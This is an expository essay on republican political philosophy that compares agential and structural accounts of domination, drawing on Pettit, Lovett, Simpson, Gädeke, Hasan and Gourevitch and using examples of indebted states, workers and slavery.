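# Structural and Agential Domination in the Global Order

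## What domination means and what is in dispute

In political philosophy, domination means being subject to social power that one does not control. The idea is most closely associated with republicanism, a tradition of thought about freedom that began in ancient Rome, ran through Machiavelli and the English and American revolutions, and returned to academic philosophy in the 1990s, largely through the historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit. Republicans hold that dominated people are unfree, whether or not anyone mistreats them. Most of their work concerns relations within one country: master and slave, husband and wife, employer and worker, government and citizen. Some have since turned to relations among states, where it is often hard to say who holds the power that constrains a poor country. Laws, markets and technical systems, now including AI systems, can narrow a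 country's choices a good deal without anyone intending it. Theorists disagree about whether that can be domination.

### The kindly master

A Roman slave might have a mild master who gave few orders, never beat him and let him spend his days much as he liked. Roman republicans would still have counted him unfree, because he had a master (*dominus*) and could live as he liked only while the master allowed it. Pettit's *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* offers the modern examples of a husband whose culture or legal system gives him powers that his wife lacks, and an employer whom the law allows to dismiss workers at will. Even if the husband and the employer are entirely benevolent and wish they did not have this power, the wife and the worker still depend on their continued goodwill.

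The case counts against the idea that freedom is the absence of interference, which Isaiah Berlin made famous in his essay "Two Concepts of Liberty". Berlin compared a free choice to a set of doors that must all be open, even those the chooser doesn't want to go through. Otherwise a prisoner could free himself by learning to like his cell. Pettit accepts this but adds that if a doorkeeper can shut any door at his own discretion, whoever walks through does so by his permission. In the interview *What Is Republicanism?* (Groupe d'études géopolitiques, 2024), Pettit applies the point to speech. A worker whose employer could punish her for criticising the government has good reason to watch her words, even if he has never punished anybody.

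So there can be domination without interference, and the reverse is also possible. A tax law interferes with everyone who has to pay the tax, but on the republican view it does not dominate them if they have an equal share of control over the government that passed it.

Some philosophers think this gives too much weight to power that nobody uses. A nurse could infect a patient's wound or push a frail patient down the stairs. Marilyn Friedman, whose objection the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) sets out, doubts that this capacity alone makes the nurse a dominator. The obvious response is to reserve the word for actual or attempted interference. But as Victoria Costa has argued, this implies that a woman who avoids her husband's interference by flattering him and keeping out of his way is not dominated, and hers looks like just the sort of life the concept should cover.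 The nurse example is also a weaker objection than it first appears, because in most places the law would punish her for harming a patient, so she is physically able to do it but cannot do it at will.

### Pettit's definition

Most later writers start from the definition in Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997). One party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in certain choices open to the other.

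Interference covers more than force. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, counts removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these as interference. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, destroying someone's bicycle removes the option of riding it, knifing the tyre replaces that option with the worse one of riding after a repair, and persuading a credulous owner that only idiots cycle misrepresents it. The interfering party may be a single person or a group organised to act as one, such as a firm or a state.

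Pettit calls a power arbitrary when it is unchecked, so that its holder can use it or not as he pleases. The word is easily misread, because in ordinary English an arbitrary decision is an unfair or groundless one, and on that reading nobody could identify domination without first settling what is fair. In Pettit's sense, a master who sets reasonable tasks for good reasons still has arbitrary power over his slave, because nothing outside his own will holds him to being reasonable. A judge who is bound by statute and open to appeal has much less arbitrary power, even if he reaches an unjust verdict. In later work Pettit prefers the less ambiguous word "uncontrolled". The check has to come from outside, so a master's promise to behave or his settled good character does not reduce his power. Penalties that make interference risky do reduce it, even if they don't make interference impossible,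 so domination comes in degrees.

The remaining phrase to explain is "certain choices". Many people can interfere with others in trivial ways, and a diner who has no say in where she sits in a café has a much less serious complaint than someone who has no say in where she lives. Pettit therefore ties the domination of a person, as opposed to a single choice, to the basic liberties, which are the choices that matter for living well in a given society. His examples include speech, religion, association, movement, owning and trading property under accepted rules, and changing jobs. The list varies with culture and technology. Everyone must also be able to exercise these liberties at the same time, which rules out a basic liberty to drive on whichever side of the road one likes. Laws and norms therefore help to define the basic liberties as well as protect them.

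Pettit uses the eyeball test to judge how much protection is enough. People have adequate security when they can look one another in the eye without anyone's power to interfere with them giving them good reason for fear or deference. The phrase is figurative, and he grants that looking people in the eye is rude in some cultures. The test concerns reasons because feelings can mislead. A timid person with secure rights may cringe before her neighbours and still be free, while a defiant slave who fears nobody is still unfree. People can also live under someone's power and discover it only years later. The test allows a good deal of inequality. One citizen may travel by private jet and another by bus, provided that the first cannot use his money to push the second around.

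### Private masters and public ones

Roman republicans had separate words for two sources of domination. *Dominium* is domination by private parties, such as masters, husbands, employers and firms. *Imperium* is domination by the state. Pettit calls these horizontal and vertical domination. Only a powerful state can protect the weak from the strong by law, but that state can then dominate the people it protects. The republican answer is to put the government under the control of its citizens, through elections but also through courts, competing public bodies and contestation, which means challenging a decision or rule through a channel that can compel an answer or a change.

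The American colonies show how the argument applies across borders. Defenders of British rule said in the 1770s that the colonists had no special complaint, since people in Britain had to obey Westminster's laws too. If only interference mattered, this was a fair point. Republicans replied, as Pettit recounts it in the Groupe d'études géopolitiques interview, that the British lived under laws made by their own government, whereas the Americans lived under a foreign master. This reply would have applied just as strongly if Westminster had governed the colonies gently and cheaply.

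Lanoszka, in *Beyond consent and coercion*, applies the idea to relations between states. On his account, a hierarchy among states involves domination when the weaker state's freedom of choice depends on the stronger state's inclinations, and when the weaker state cannot decide for itself to leave peacefully. Republicans use the term "free state" for a state that escapes such outside power and governs itself under its citizens' control. Pettit assumes that the domination of a collective matters because of its effects on its members. The examples of indebted states below can be read with or without that assumption.

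### Three claims in one phrase

In all these cases somebody holds the power, whether a master, an employer or Westminster. Social structures are a harder case. A social structure is a lasting pattern of rules, norms, practices and resources that gives people unequal positions and that many people reproduce, mostly through their ordinary activities. Labour markets and caste systems are examples. No single person can change a social structure, but people make these structures and could in principle arrange them differently. The global order is the collection of social structures that reach across borders: treaties and international organisations, rules for trade and lending, currency and bond markets, military alliances, and the expectations that states have of one another. No government runs the global order, though many governments and firms shape it, some far more than others.

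The phrase "structural domination", common in writing on this subject, covers at least three claims. One is that structures give dominators their power. Another is that structures force people to accept some dominator, but not any particular one. The boldest is that structures themselves dominate. Many people accept the first claim and reject the other two.

A supermarket manager who could sack a worker for a political remark has that power because the law permits dismissal at will, there is no union, and other jobs nearby are scarce, not because of his personality. If those conditions changed, his power would shrink or disappear. Bryan (2022), in *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market*, notes that a slave owner's power likewise depends on a legal system that grants and protects it. He also quotes Pettit as saying that people usually have dominating power because of how a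 society is organised, economically or legally, and may have it without wanting it.

A poor state may owe most of its foreign debt to one lender and be unable to pay. An insolvent company could go to a bankruptcy court, but the state cannot, because, as Just Money's *Sovereign Debt Architecture, Suspended* (2022) observes, no treaty provides a global procedure for restructuring the debts of states. Its government has to bargain with the lender, which can withhold relief until the government commits itself to structural adjustment, usually spending cuts and the sale of public companies. Much of the lender's power comes from a gap in international law, but the lender is still the one who holds that power. Both examples are cases of agential domination, which is domination by an identifiable person, organised group, firm or state that can interfere at will. Where the dominator's power comes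 from laws, norms or markets, as it does here, the fuller name is structurally enabled domination. Pettit himself is willing to call it "a sort of structural domination", which makes the literature harder to follow, but theorists agree that structures can empower people in this way.

The labour republicans of the nineteenth-century United States were concerned with something different. They argued in one of their journals that because a few people owned the land and the tools, the worker "cannot produce without giving himself a boss, or master". Suppose that the supermarket worker has not yet found a job. No manager can sack her, and she can turn down any one employer, but she cannot turn them all down because she has no savings and nothing to produce with. *Capitalism, Class Conflict, and Domination* takes up Marx's version of this point, that workers belong to the capitalist class but to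 no capitalist in particular. The political theorist Alex Gourevitch, who recovered the labour republican writings, concludes that structural domination exists in the labour market before anyone signs a contract.

An indebted state can be in the same position. Suppose its old loans fall due next year and it needs foreign currency for fuel and medicine. A bond fund, a powerful neighbour and an international lender each offer money, and each would gain wide discretion over the government's later budgets. The government can refuse any one of these offers, but not all three. *What is really owed*, a thesis on sovereign debt, argues that the whole regime of sovereign borrowing and lending leaves those in disadvantaged positions open to structural domination when the debt is accrued.

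Theorists dispute whether this is domination or only the prospect of it. Before a contract is signed, no particular employer or lender has power over the worker or the state. Gourevitch attributes the power to the owners of productive property, while others attribute it to the property system that leaves the worker no way to avoid dealing with them. Bryan reports that Pettit and Frank Lovett, another republican theorist, treat free exchange in a competitive market as a model of non-domination, since a worker with other offers can easily leave a bad employer. It is also somewhat unclear what it means to have no reasonable alternative. For example, a worker might be able to live on a relative's money for a while, and it is not obvious whether that should count.

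Rafeeq Hasan, in *Republicanism and Structural Domination* (2021), holds that institutions themselves dominate. In the case of the worker whose manager can dismiss her at will, Hasan could accept all the facts as Pettit would report them, but he disagrees with Pettit about what dominates her and says it is labour law. Domination attributed to a social structure, with no particular dominator, is called impersonal domination.

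Suppose several thousand small investors sell the indebted state's bonds in the same week, each hoping to avoid a loss. Interest rates jump, and the government cancels a hospital programme to meet the bill. None of the investors asked for that, and none could have prevented it by keeping their bonds. William Clare Roberts finds in Marx a reason to call such a situation domination. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the argument, market forces override a producer's own judgement about what is best much as a master's will overrides a slave's, and the producer can contest them only by competing harder within the market. Republicans usually reply, in what Hasan calls the facilitation view, that agents dominate *through* structures, and that a structure with no agent behind it may be harmful or unjust without dominating anyone.

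Both sides can agree that the worker and the state have a serious grievance, but they disagree partly about who should answer it. Pettit argues that a complaint of injustice must be addressed to someone, though not necessarily to a wrongdoer. When a new technology makes people's skills worthless, nobody may be to blame, but those people can still turn to their government, which can put things right. This works within a country that has a functioning government, but the state that has just closed a hospital programme to make its interest payments has no government above it to turn to.

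## The view that domination needs a dominator

On the view Pettit and Lovett share, the indebted state was not dominated when small investors sold its bonds, however much harm they did, because nobody was in the position of a master. No single investor could decide whether the hospital programme survived, and the investors had not formed a body that could.

The view that domination needs a dominator rests on three premises: domination is a complaint that people have against other people, it consists in dependence on somebody's will, and only agents have wills. It follows that laws, norms and markets can make domination possible but cannot dominate anyone.

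### The argument

A drought can ruin a farmer as thoroughly as a landlord can, but it dominates her only figuratively, and it would be odd for her to resent it. Pettit relies on this idea in *Domination and Subordination*, his draft of September 2026 and the latest statement of his theory. Much of the draft replies to the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who thinks republicans should object to people ranking below others rather than to people being exposed to power. But both think political philosophy is organised around complaints against agents for what they do or fail to do.

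Requiring a dominator does not by itself rule out domination by structures, because people make structures, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Someone who complains about property law is therefore complaining about other people, even if she can't name any of them.

The argument therefore depends mainly on the second premise, that domination consists in dependence on a will. In Lovett's words, "to be dominated is to have a master". The main evidence for this premise is the example of the kindly master, but the example shows only that dependence on a will is enough for domination, not that domination requires it. Hasan and the philosopher Dorothea Gädeke, who tie domination to unequal standing under a society's laws and norms, can agree with everything republicans say about the slave.

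Pettit's case for the restriction is partly historical. He argues that words like "master" and "despot" have always meant someone with power over others. There is also a theoretical reason. Everyone lives among prices, fashions, languages and family expectations that they don't control and that narrow their options every day. If all of these dominated people, domination would be a normal part of life in any society, and saying that a lender dominates a country would hardly be an accusation. Philosophers call this fault cheap domination. Requiring a master is a simple way to avoid it. A structural theorist could also avoid it by saying which structures count and which don't, but she would then have to explain the difference.

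The premise that only agents have wills depends on what an agent is. Pettit defines an agent as a system that can reliably bring about some goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of those circumstances. A person meets this definition, and so does a well-organised firm or government. The definition does not mention human beings, so it leaves open whether some AI systems qualify. A bond market does not seem to meet it, because its prices respond to news but the market pursues no goal through changing conditions. One can see the kindly master's power by asking what would happen if he changed his mind, but one cannot ask this about a bond market.

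To dominate someone, an agent must also have a real choice about whether to interfere. *Up Close and Personal*, a conference paper that defends the agential view of employment, gives an example in which a kidnapper forces someone at gunpoint to guard a prisoner. The kidnapper dominates both of them, but the guard does not dominate the prisoner, because the guard's will has nothing to do with the prisoner's situation.

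### What a dominator has to know

Pettit adds that the dominator must know he has power over the weaker party, though she need not know it. Someone who has the means to interfere in another person's basic liberties but doesn't know it has what Pettit calls a "material power of interfering". In his view this is not yet a power of interference, because a person cannot use means he does not know he has.

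Suppose a bank's loan contract with a poor state includes a clause, copied from an old template, that lets the bank demand full repayment at any time. Nobody on either side has noticed the clause. According to Pettit's condition, the bank does not dominate the state through the clause until someone at the bank notices it. Kolodny objects that republicans accept only external constraints as protection, and ignorance is hardly one. He adds that a power of this sort will probably come to light. Pettit considers the first point irrelevant. He grants the second, but thinks it shows only that domination is likely to arise, not that it already exists.

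He could also point out that ignorance blocks interference in a way that kindness does not. If the bank knew about the clause but was too kind to use it, it could use it as soon as it had a change of heart, whereas a bank that didn't know about the clause would first have to discover it, whatever its ill will. The condition still has the awkward consequence that a powerful firm could avoid dominating people by taking care not to find out what it can do to them.

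It is also unclear how much the dominator has to know. A slave owner knows exactly whom his decisions affect, but *Up Close and Personal* notes that Pettit also counts as dominators the distant owners of a large corporation, who may know their workers only as numbers on a page. He also counts a corporation that could wreck a town's economy by leaving, even though its directors could not say which restaurants would close. It seems to be enough that the dominator knows what kind of power it has and roughly what kind of people are subject to it.

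### One borrower and two lenders

In *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), Lovett holds that domination has three conditions, each of which comes in degrees, so cases can be compared. The weaker party depends on the relationship, the stronger party has more power within it, and that power is arbitrary. A party's dependence is determined by its exit cost, meaning what it would lose by leaving. Lovett considers power arbitrary to the extent that no effective rules or procedures known to everyone concerned constrain its use. Domination requires all three conditions, and it increases when any one of them increases while the others stay fixed.

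Suppose a small state has borrowed $1.5 billion from a neighbouring government and $500 million from a regional development bank, both at 5 per cent interest. Any other lender would charge it 9 per cent. Replacing the neighbour's loan would cost an extra $60 million a year, and replacing the bank's loan an extra $20 million, so the state depends more on the neighbour.

Power is unequal in both relationships. If either lender demanded repayment, the state would be in serious trouble, whereas both lenders could absorb a default. If the state's debt were so large that a default would bring down the neighbour's banks, the neighbour would have to be more careful, and the imbalance would be smaller.

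The lenders differ most in how arbitrary their power is. The neighbour's contract allows it to demand repayment at thirty days' notice without giving a reason. The bank may do so only if the state breaks published conditions, and an independent panel hears any dispute. The neighbour dominates the state more, even though it has never asked for anything and the bank's conditions might be unpleasant, for example a limit on public-sector pay. The neighbour's foreign minister could mention the loan in the week before a vote at the United Nations, and the state would have to vote as the neighbour wanted.

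Now suppose the bank offers to take over the neighbour's loan at 6 per cent. Leaving the neighbour would cost the state only $15 million a year, a quarter of what it cost before. The neighbour's hold on the state has weakened, although the neighbour has done nothing differently and the state has not accepted the offer. This is why some republicans put so much faith in competition.

Exit can also involve losses besides money. According to *Up Close and Personal*, a worker who changes jobs gives up security and the professional and social standing she had built up in her old workplace, even if she finds another job at once. Her new boss is much like the last one, and her old employer usually loses very little by replacing her. A state that changes lenders may be in a similar position if the new lender wants the same discretion as the old one.

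### When a group can dominate

Suppose next that the two lenders privately agree not to take over each other's loans. The bank withdraws its offer, so leaving the neighbour would again cost the state $60 million a year. This makes the state more dependent, although neither contract has changed. It seems natural to say that the lenders now dominate it together.

Two lenders with an agreement are easy to recognise as a group, but people can also have power over someone together without agreeing on anything, which is a problem for the agential view. The political scientist Keith Dowding observed in 2011 that, whatever a person wants to do, some other people could always stop her if they joined forces. If this amounts to domination, then everybody dominates everybody, and no law could prevent it. Dowding calls this the coalition problem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The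 objection is again that a theory counts too much as domination, though the agential view had seemed well protected from that charge.

Pettit's early answer, which he worked out with the philosopher Christian List, was that a collection of people can dominate only if it is a group agent. Its members must have organised themselves to form aims and judgements and act on them as one, as a firm or a state does. The students in a lecture hall may all despise their professor, and they could drive him out if they all rose at once. But they have no common plan and no way of making one, so on this view they do not dominate him. That would change if they had agreed to force him off campus the next time he set an unexpected quiz.

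Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that Pettit cannot consistently give this answer. Republicans say that a state dominates its citizens unless they control it, and that citizens ultimately control it by being ready to resist. But the people are not a group agent, because they disagree about most things and nobody can speak for all of them. If only group agents have power as groups, the people have no power over the state, so the state dominates everyone.

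Some groups must therefore have power without being group agents. Simpson borrows an example from Pettit, in which holidaymakers on a beach see a swimmer in difficulty and can save him by forming a chain. None of them could do it alone, and they have no leader or rules, but it would be strange to deny that they can do it together. Simpson calls such a group a team. He objects to Pettit that if teams can have power to rescue or to resist, they can also have power to do harm, even before they have formed.

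Simpson asks us to imagine a strong young Dalit, from the group once called untouchables, drawing water from a well that higher castes also use. He carries a knife and could fight off any one attacker, but not several. Everyone in the village has come to reject the caste system, and he draws his water without worry. Simpson argues that the villagers still dominate him, because they would succeed if they all decided to attack him together and nothing else changed. Only their moral convictions prevent it, and republicans have always denied that the good intentions of the powerful make anyone free. The same is true of anyone who lives among other people. So we all dominate one another unless groups like the villagers lack this sort of power, in which case the state dominates us all.

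Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, reply that a set of people may want to act together and still be unable to. They describe a woman who jogs the same route through a city park every evening. Any two people who live nearby could successfully attack her, though none could do it alone. Two neighbours who want to attack her still can't do so unless each knows that the other wants to, each knows that the other knows, and both have some plan in mind, such as where and when to meet. In a reasonably healthy society, neither is likely to learn what the other wants, because sounding out a neighbour is risky. The two do not dominate the jogger, though they would if they found each other and made a plan.

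The test, then, is whether everything is in place except the decision to interfere. Lovett later used the term "latent team" for people who, because of their particular situation, have already solved the problems of acting together or are about to. They need not have formed any intention to act.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this idea to separate the professor from a homeless man who walks into an expensive restaurant hoping to use the toilet. A student who charged the lectern would have no reason to expect anyone to follow. A diner who told the homeless man to leave could count on support from the staff and the other diners, and everyone there, including the homeless man, knows it. Even if the diners have never met, they are a latent team and dominate him, whether or not anybody speaks. Lovett and Pettit say the same of white customers in a café in the early twentieth-century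 American South when a Black customer came in.

This also suggests how the people can control a government without dominating each other. In a healthy democracy, anyone who protests against a serious abuse of power can expect others to join or at least support the protest, but nobody can expect such help in attacking a randomly chosen neighbour. Pettit's 2026 draft distinguishes groups that can make new plans as circumstances change, such as a local council, from groups that can only carry out plans they already have, such as the lifesavers whom the council hires for the beach. Both can dominate, as the lifesavers would if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. This is a change for Pettit, who had previously refused to credit teams with a will in the full sense. He thinks the people are like the lifesavers because elections, courts and protest give them ready plans for restraining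 a government but none for persecuting an individual. He borrows Lovett's comparison with drivers, who can together avoid collisions by following the rules of the road without having any plan for attacking cyclists.

The comparison is more convincing for a randomly chosen citizen than for a member of an unpopular minority, because an election can give a hostile majority the plan it needs. Pettit relies on general laws and independent courts to prevent that.

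People who could very easily become a team also remain a problem. Simpson describes a slave with three kind masters, any two of whom could interfere with him if they worked together. The slave would be wise to keep all three happy. Lovett and Pettit accept this, but they say he has reason to fear the likelihood that a dominating team will form, not a power that anyone has yet. They explain that the eyeball test was only meant to show whether someone has enough protection against a power that already exists. Their reply is consistent, but it implies that the slave needs to flatter people who do not dominate him, even though republicans usually treat the need to flatter the powerful as a mark of domination.

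For the indebted state, a lot depends on what kind of group its creditors form. Lovett and Pettit use the word "multitude" for people who affect a result only through the sum of their separate actions, as shoppers affect prices. The small investors who sold their bonds were a multitude. A committee of creditors with a chairman and voting rules would be a group agent. A handful of funds might fall between the two if they have held out together against other governments and each fund expects the others to do so again. These funds would be a latent team even without a contract or committee.

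### Structures as sources of power

The diners dominate the homeless man because they share norms about who belongs in a restaurant. Without those norms, they would be no more dangerous to him than the students are to the professor. So anyone who holds the agential view needs facts about social structure even to identify the dominators.

Defenders of this view readily accept that structures can facilitate domination, which is why Hasan calls theirs the facilitation view. Lovett and Pettit allow that structures can be said to dominate people in a "derived sense", meaning that they help someone else to do it. They call it a misconception that republicans see domination as a private matter between two parties. For example, Northerners who enforced the Fugitive Slave Act helped to maintain slavery, and employers who refused to hire women made wives more dependent on their husbands.

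Gourevitch thinks that people like these should count as dominators too. A Roman slave depended on his owner and also on the citizens who caught runaways and upheld the law of slavery, so he had what Gourevitch calls "many masters". Similarly, every owner of productive property helps ensure that workers must work for somebody. *Up Close and Personal* replies that there is no reason to count only the owners. A think tank employee who writes in praise of free markets also helps sustain the system, and so does a worker who is ready to uphold property law. On Gourevitch's reasoning, that worker would be one of her own masters, which again looks like cheap domination.

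On the agential view, who dominates and who deserves criticism are separate questions. Someone who does not dominate can still be to blame, so the view is less lenient than it may seem. *Up Close and Personal* compares two men under nineteenth-century English marriage law. One is married, campaigns tirelessly for reform and refuses to use his legal powers over his wife. The other is a bachelor who loudly defends the law. Only the married man dominates a wife, but the bachelor is plainly the worse of the two.

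The political theorist Michael Thompson has the opposite worry, that the agential view finds too many dominators. A factory owner who moves production abroad for cheaper labour may be doing only what competition requires of him. If he has no real choice, he is like the guard at gunpoint, and the logic of the market determines what happens to his workers. *Up Close and Personal* gives two answers. Even an owner with no freedom over profit could harass his workers or put pressure on their politics. And competition rarely leaves an owner without any acceptable alternative, since a lower profit is much easier to accept than death. The second answer is weaker for a firm close to bankruptcy, but the first still applies. The paper concedes that Thompson is right about prediction, since the way to find out how employers will behave is to study their incentives and not their characters.

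A lender may have power over a state because there is no bankruptcy procedure for states. Appealing to the lender's conscience would not reduce that power, and another lender just like it could take its place. A treaty that created such a procedure would do more to reduce lenders' power. Someone who holds the agential view can also recommend this reform without calling the gap in the law a dominator.

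### Having to accept some master

The hardest cases for the agential view are an unemployed worker with no savings and a state that must choose among three lenders, because each must accept some master but does not yet have one.

In his 2026 draft, Pettit distinguishes cases where it is possible *for* an existing agent to interfere with someone from cases where it is only possible *that* such an agent will emerge. In the first case she is already under the agent's power, and that alone is grounds for complaint, however unlikely the agent is to use it against her. In the second case nobody dominates her yet, and she has reason to worry only to the extent that such an agent is likely to emerge. Simpson notes that Pettit earlier used the terms "virtual" or "potential" domination for the threat from a powerful group that might one day organise itself. A labour market that leaves people with nothing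 to live on creates potential domination in this sense.

The word "potential" makes this sound less serious than it is. A worker who will run out of food next month is almost certain to end up under some employer's power, so on Pettit's own account her worry should be close to its maximum. Pettit wants welfare laws to protect people before they have a master. The laws would ensure that people have the means to exercise their basic liberties, partly so that others cannot exploit their plight to get them to sign contracts under which they are likely to be dominated.

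*Up Close and Personal* considers a version of the case in which the damage has already begun. A town that badly needs jobs may cut its regulations and rewrite its laws to attract a large company, as communities did when they competed for a new Amazon headquarters. The town already behaves like a courtier, though no company has power over it yet. The paper acknowledges that this looks like the exercise of someone's power and does not fit easily into a theory of personal domination. It argues that the town's behaviour invites a relationship of personal domination, and that anyone who objects to such a relationship has reason enough to object to the conditions that make towns seek it.

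This is a good answer because it explains why the situation is bad and gives republicans a reason to change it, without adding new dominators to the theory. But it makes the wrong depend entirely on what comes later. Suppose a treaty put every lender in the world under strict rules, with an independent tribunal to hear complaints, and poor states still could not manage without foreign loans. On the agential view, lenders would dominate these states only slightly or not at all, and having to borrow from somebody would be a hardship for them but not domination. Gourevitch rejects the corresponding conclusion about workers, arguing that even with a basic income and plenty of employers to choose from, they would still have to work for one of them.

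## The view that social structures can dominate

Gourevitch uses the term "structural domination" for the need to work for some employer. Other philosophers use it for theories that differ on what dominates, whom it dominates and what is wrong with the domination.

### The mugger in the park

In *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, Gädeke (2020) asks what republicans should say about a mugger who points a gun at someone in a park at twilight and threatens to shoot unless the victim hands over his valuables. Pettit has said that the mugger dominates his victim, which is plausible because whatever the victim does next, he does only because the mugger lets him.

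It is harder to say when this domination began. Republicans hold that power can dominate without anyone using it, so on their view the mugger could dominate without drawing his gun. But if carrying the gun was enough, he already dominated everyone he could shoot, including a sunbather who never noticed him. If instead he dominated only the person he threatened, then domination depends on what the mugger does, and it is unclear how it differs from interference.

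Pettit's theory limits how many people the mugger dominates. The mugger's power must be ready for use, so a gun he left at home doesn't count. He must also be aware of the people he could use it on, which excludes visitors he hasn't noticed at the far end of the park. But if he has noticed twenty people and threatened one, Pettit still has to say whether the mugger dominates the other nineteen.

Gädeke thinks the answer depends on the society around the park. She calls power opportunistic if it disappears when favourable circumstances change, and robust if social norms and practices sustain it through such changes. In a society where men and women are equals, a rapist who finds a woman alone has only opportunistic power, because anyone who turns up will stop him and he will face punishment. In a sexist society his power is robust. It makes no difference whether he is strong, whether she has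 trained in self-defence or whether there are witnesses. Even if someone calls the police, rape cases hardly ever reach court and almost never end in a conviction.

In her view, only robust power can dominate. An ordinary criminal whom the police have not yet caught endangers everyone in the park but dominates nobody, not even the person he is pointing his gun at. In a society that tolerates or even encourages the mugging of women, the same man would dominate the women he has noticed. He could overpower the men too, but he would not dominate them, because he would be punished for mugging them.

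The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with a man who has just escaped from slavery in the American South and robs an elderly slave owner. He could beat the old man to death because nobody is there to stop him. Still, it would be strange to call him the dominator, since the law treats him as property and protects the person he is robbing.

Pettit could say that his theory already allows for this. He counts power as dominating when its holder can interfere with little difficulty or risk, and sexist norms make it easier and safer for men to interfere with women. Gädeke replies that if what mattered was how difficult or risky an attack was for the mugger, a woman could protect herself by carrying pepper spray or a gun, and it would be unclear why she needed better laws. A gun might make her safer, but the police and the courts would not respect her any more than before.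 Another problem is that even excellent institutions cannot prevent every crime. If each remaining criminal dominates people, republicans can only hope to make interference unlikely, which is how their critics have always described the theory. On Gädeke's account, a society can eliminate domination completely even if some crime continues, and it confirms the victims' equal status when it punishes the offenders.

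It is still odd to say that a man with a gun at his head is not dominated. Gädeke answers that the mugger takes away some of his choices but not his standing as a free person. This is easier to accept for a two-minute robbery than for a two-year kidnapping. She treats a long kidnapping as a borderline case and asks why the neighbours noticed nothing and why the police failed to respond, but sometimes the explanation will just be that the kidnapper was clever.

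### The woman who avoids every master

If domination needs supporting norms, it also needs people who sustain those norms. Gädeke therefore describes domination by an identifiable person, which she calls interpersonal domination, as a relation among three parties: a dominator, the person he dominates, and many peripheral agents. Peripheral agents, a term she adapts from the philosopher Thomas Wartenberg, do not themselves dominate the person, but their conduct upholds the dominator's power. In her imagined sexist society, most people regard sexual harassment as flirting and a woman's refusal as part of the flirtation. A husband's power over his wife depends on all the men and women who act on this view or quietly accept it.

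The same person can be both dominator and dominated. A white businesswoman, for example, may have power over her workers and still be subject to sexist norms. People can also be dominators without choosing to be, because domination is a position rather than an action, so the husband dominates his wife even if he resents his privileges.

Pettit could accept most of this so far. The disagreement begins with the case of a woman in the same society who avoids relationships with men altogether. She works at a helpdesk for women and lives in a women's housing project, and no man is in a position to interfere with her at will. She still passes advertisements that use women's bodies to sell cars, sees films that celebrate submissive women, and hears men comment on her looks in the street. If she objects, people will conclude that something is wrong with her. She has no say in what these practices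 mean or in how others interpret her behaviour.

Pettit would say that the woman is at risk of domination, and will be dominated only if she comes under the power of, for example, a husband or a male employer. Gädeke thinks the woman is dominated already, because she depends on the "impersonal, accumulated will" of everyone who reproduces the sexist norms. Gädeke calls this second kind systemic domination, a phrase that the political theorist Cécile Laborde uses for something else. As in interpersonal domination, the wrong is that the woman lacks the standing of someone whose voice counts. On this view, the women in the park whom the mugger has not noticed are also subject to systemic domination, both before he arrives and after he leaves, and hiding behind a tree protects them only from him.

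There may be less drastic ways to explain why these women have more reason to complain than the men. *Being Free, Feeling Free*, a law article, proposes that people who fear attack under racial or gender oppression suffer "contingent domination". Whether they do depends on how likely an attack is, given the evidence and judged from the victims' point of view. This would explain the fear of walking through the park. It would less easily explain the advertisements and films, from which the woman would still learn what others think of her even if nobody ever attacked her.

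Gädeke sets two limits on systemic domination that make it a more modest idea than it sounds. One is that the system has no power beyond that of the people who act within it, and she says explicitly that systemic domination is not agentless. Sexist norms, for example, consist of what countless people do and expect each day, and if they all stopped, nothing would be left to dominate anyone.

A structure also dominates only if it systematically empowers some people while disempowering others. Gädeke added a point about language because Pettit pressed her on it. Nobody chooses the grammar of their native language, and it constrains what they can say. But it also allows them to communicate, and any speaker can help change it by using words in new ways. So language does not usually dominate its speakers. It might if a country's courts heard cases only in the majority's language, because some citizens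 would then have a power in court that others lacked.

An absence of rules can also meet this condition. In a state of nature, without law or police, strong people have systematic power over weak ones, and Gädeke counts this as domination because people could end it by setting up institutions. On her view, a missing rule, such as the lack of a bankruptcy procedure for states, could therefore be enough if it regularly favours one side.

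### Institutions in place of masters

Gädeke counts the slave's master as a dominator and adds the system of norms behind him. In *Republicanism and Structural Domination*, Hasan says that the institution of slavery itself dominates, rather than the master, and he says the same of labour law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks individuals as such never dominate anyone. In his view, the people who suffer are those to whom laws and customs give a lower standing, and that unequal standing is the wrong.

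Hasan mainly objects that the opposing view, on which agents dominate through structures, makes domination independent of social conditions. On that view, a tyrant who rules by law and custom and a bandit who robs people in an alley would be doing the same thing by different means, since each has uncontrolled power over somebody's choices. Hasan thinks this misdescribes slavery. He also points to people who don't have to choose a master but cannot escape conditions in which someone may enslave them at any time. Although these people have no owner, they still have ample grounds to complain about the law.

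The theory explains why it makes so little difference to a slave when one owner sells her to another. It has more trouble explaining what happens when a master frees a slave. The institution of slavery stays the same, but his decision changes her life completely. Hasan could correctly reply that she now falls under a different part of the law, but the law let her master decide which part would apply to her, and that looks very much like the power that Pettit calls domination. Gädeke can describe both facts because her account of domination includes both the master and the institution.

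### Workers who must find some employer

Gourevitch's version is closer than Hasan's to the agential view, because he names the owners of productive property as the dominators. He thinks workers have no reasonable alternative to selling their labour, since they cannot steal, cannot count on the charity of the rich and cannot all become owners. As the labour republicans put it, workers "assent but they do not consent" to the wage contract. The wrong is that workers have to put themselves under somebody's power to live.

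Bryan defends the conclusion but thinks the argument needs two repairs. First, Gourevitch doesn't explain what makes an alternative reasonable. Bryan starts from the philosopher G. A. Cohen's definition, which says that one option is not an acceptable alternative to another if it is both worse and particularly bad. A worker choosing between two excellent jobs is not forced to take the better one, because the worse one is still good. To decide what counts as particularly bad, Bryan considers Serena Olsaretti's suggestion that an option is unacceptable if it means giving up a basic need. He admits that this leaves borderline cases, but it is enough to show that going hungry is not a reasonable alternative to working.

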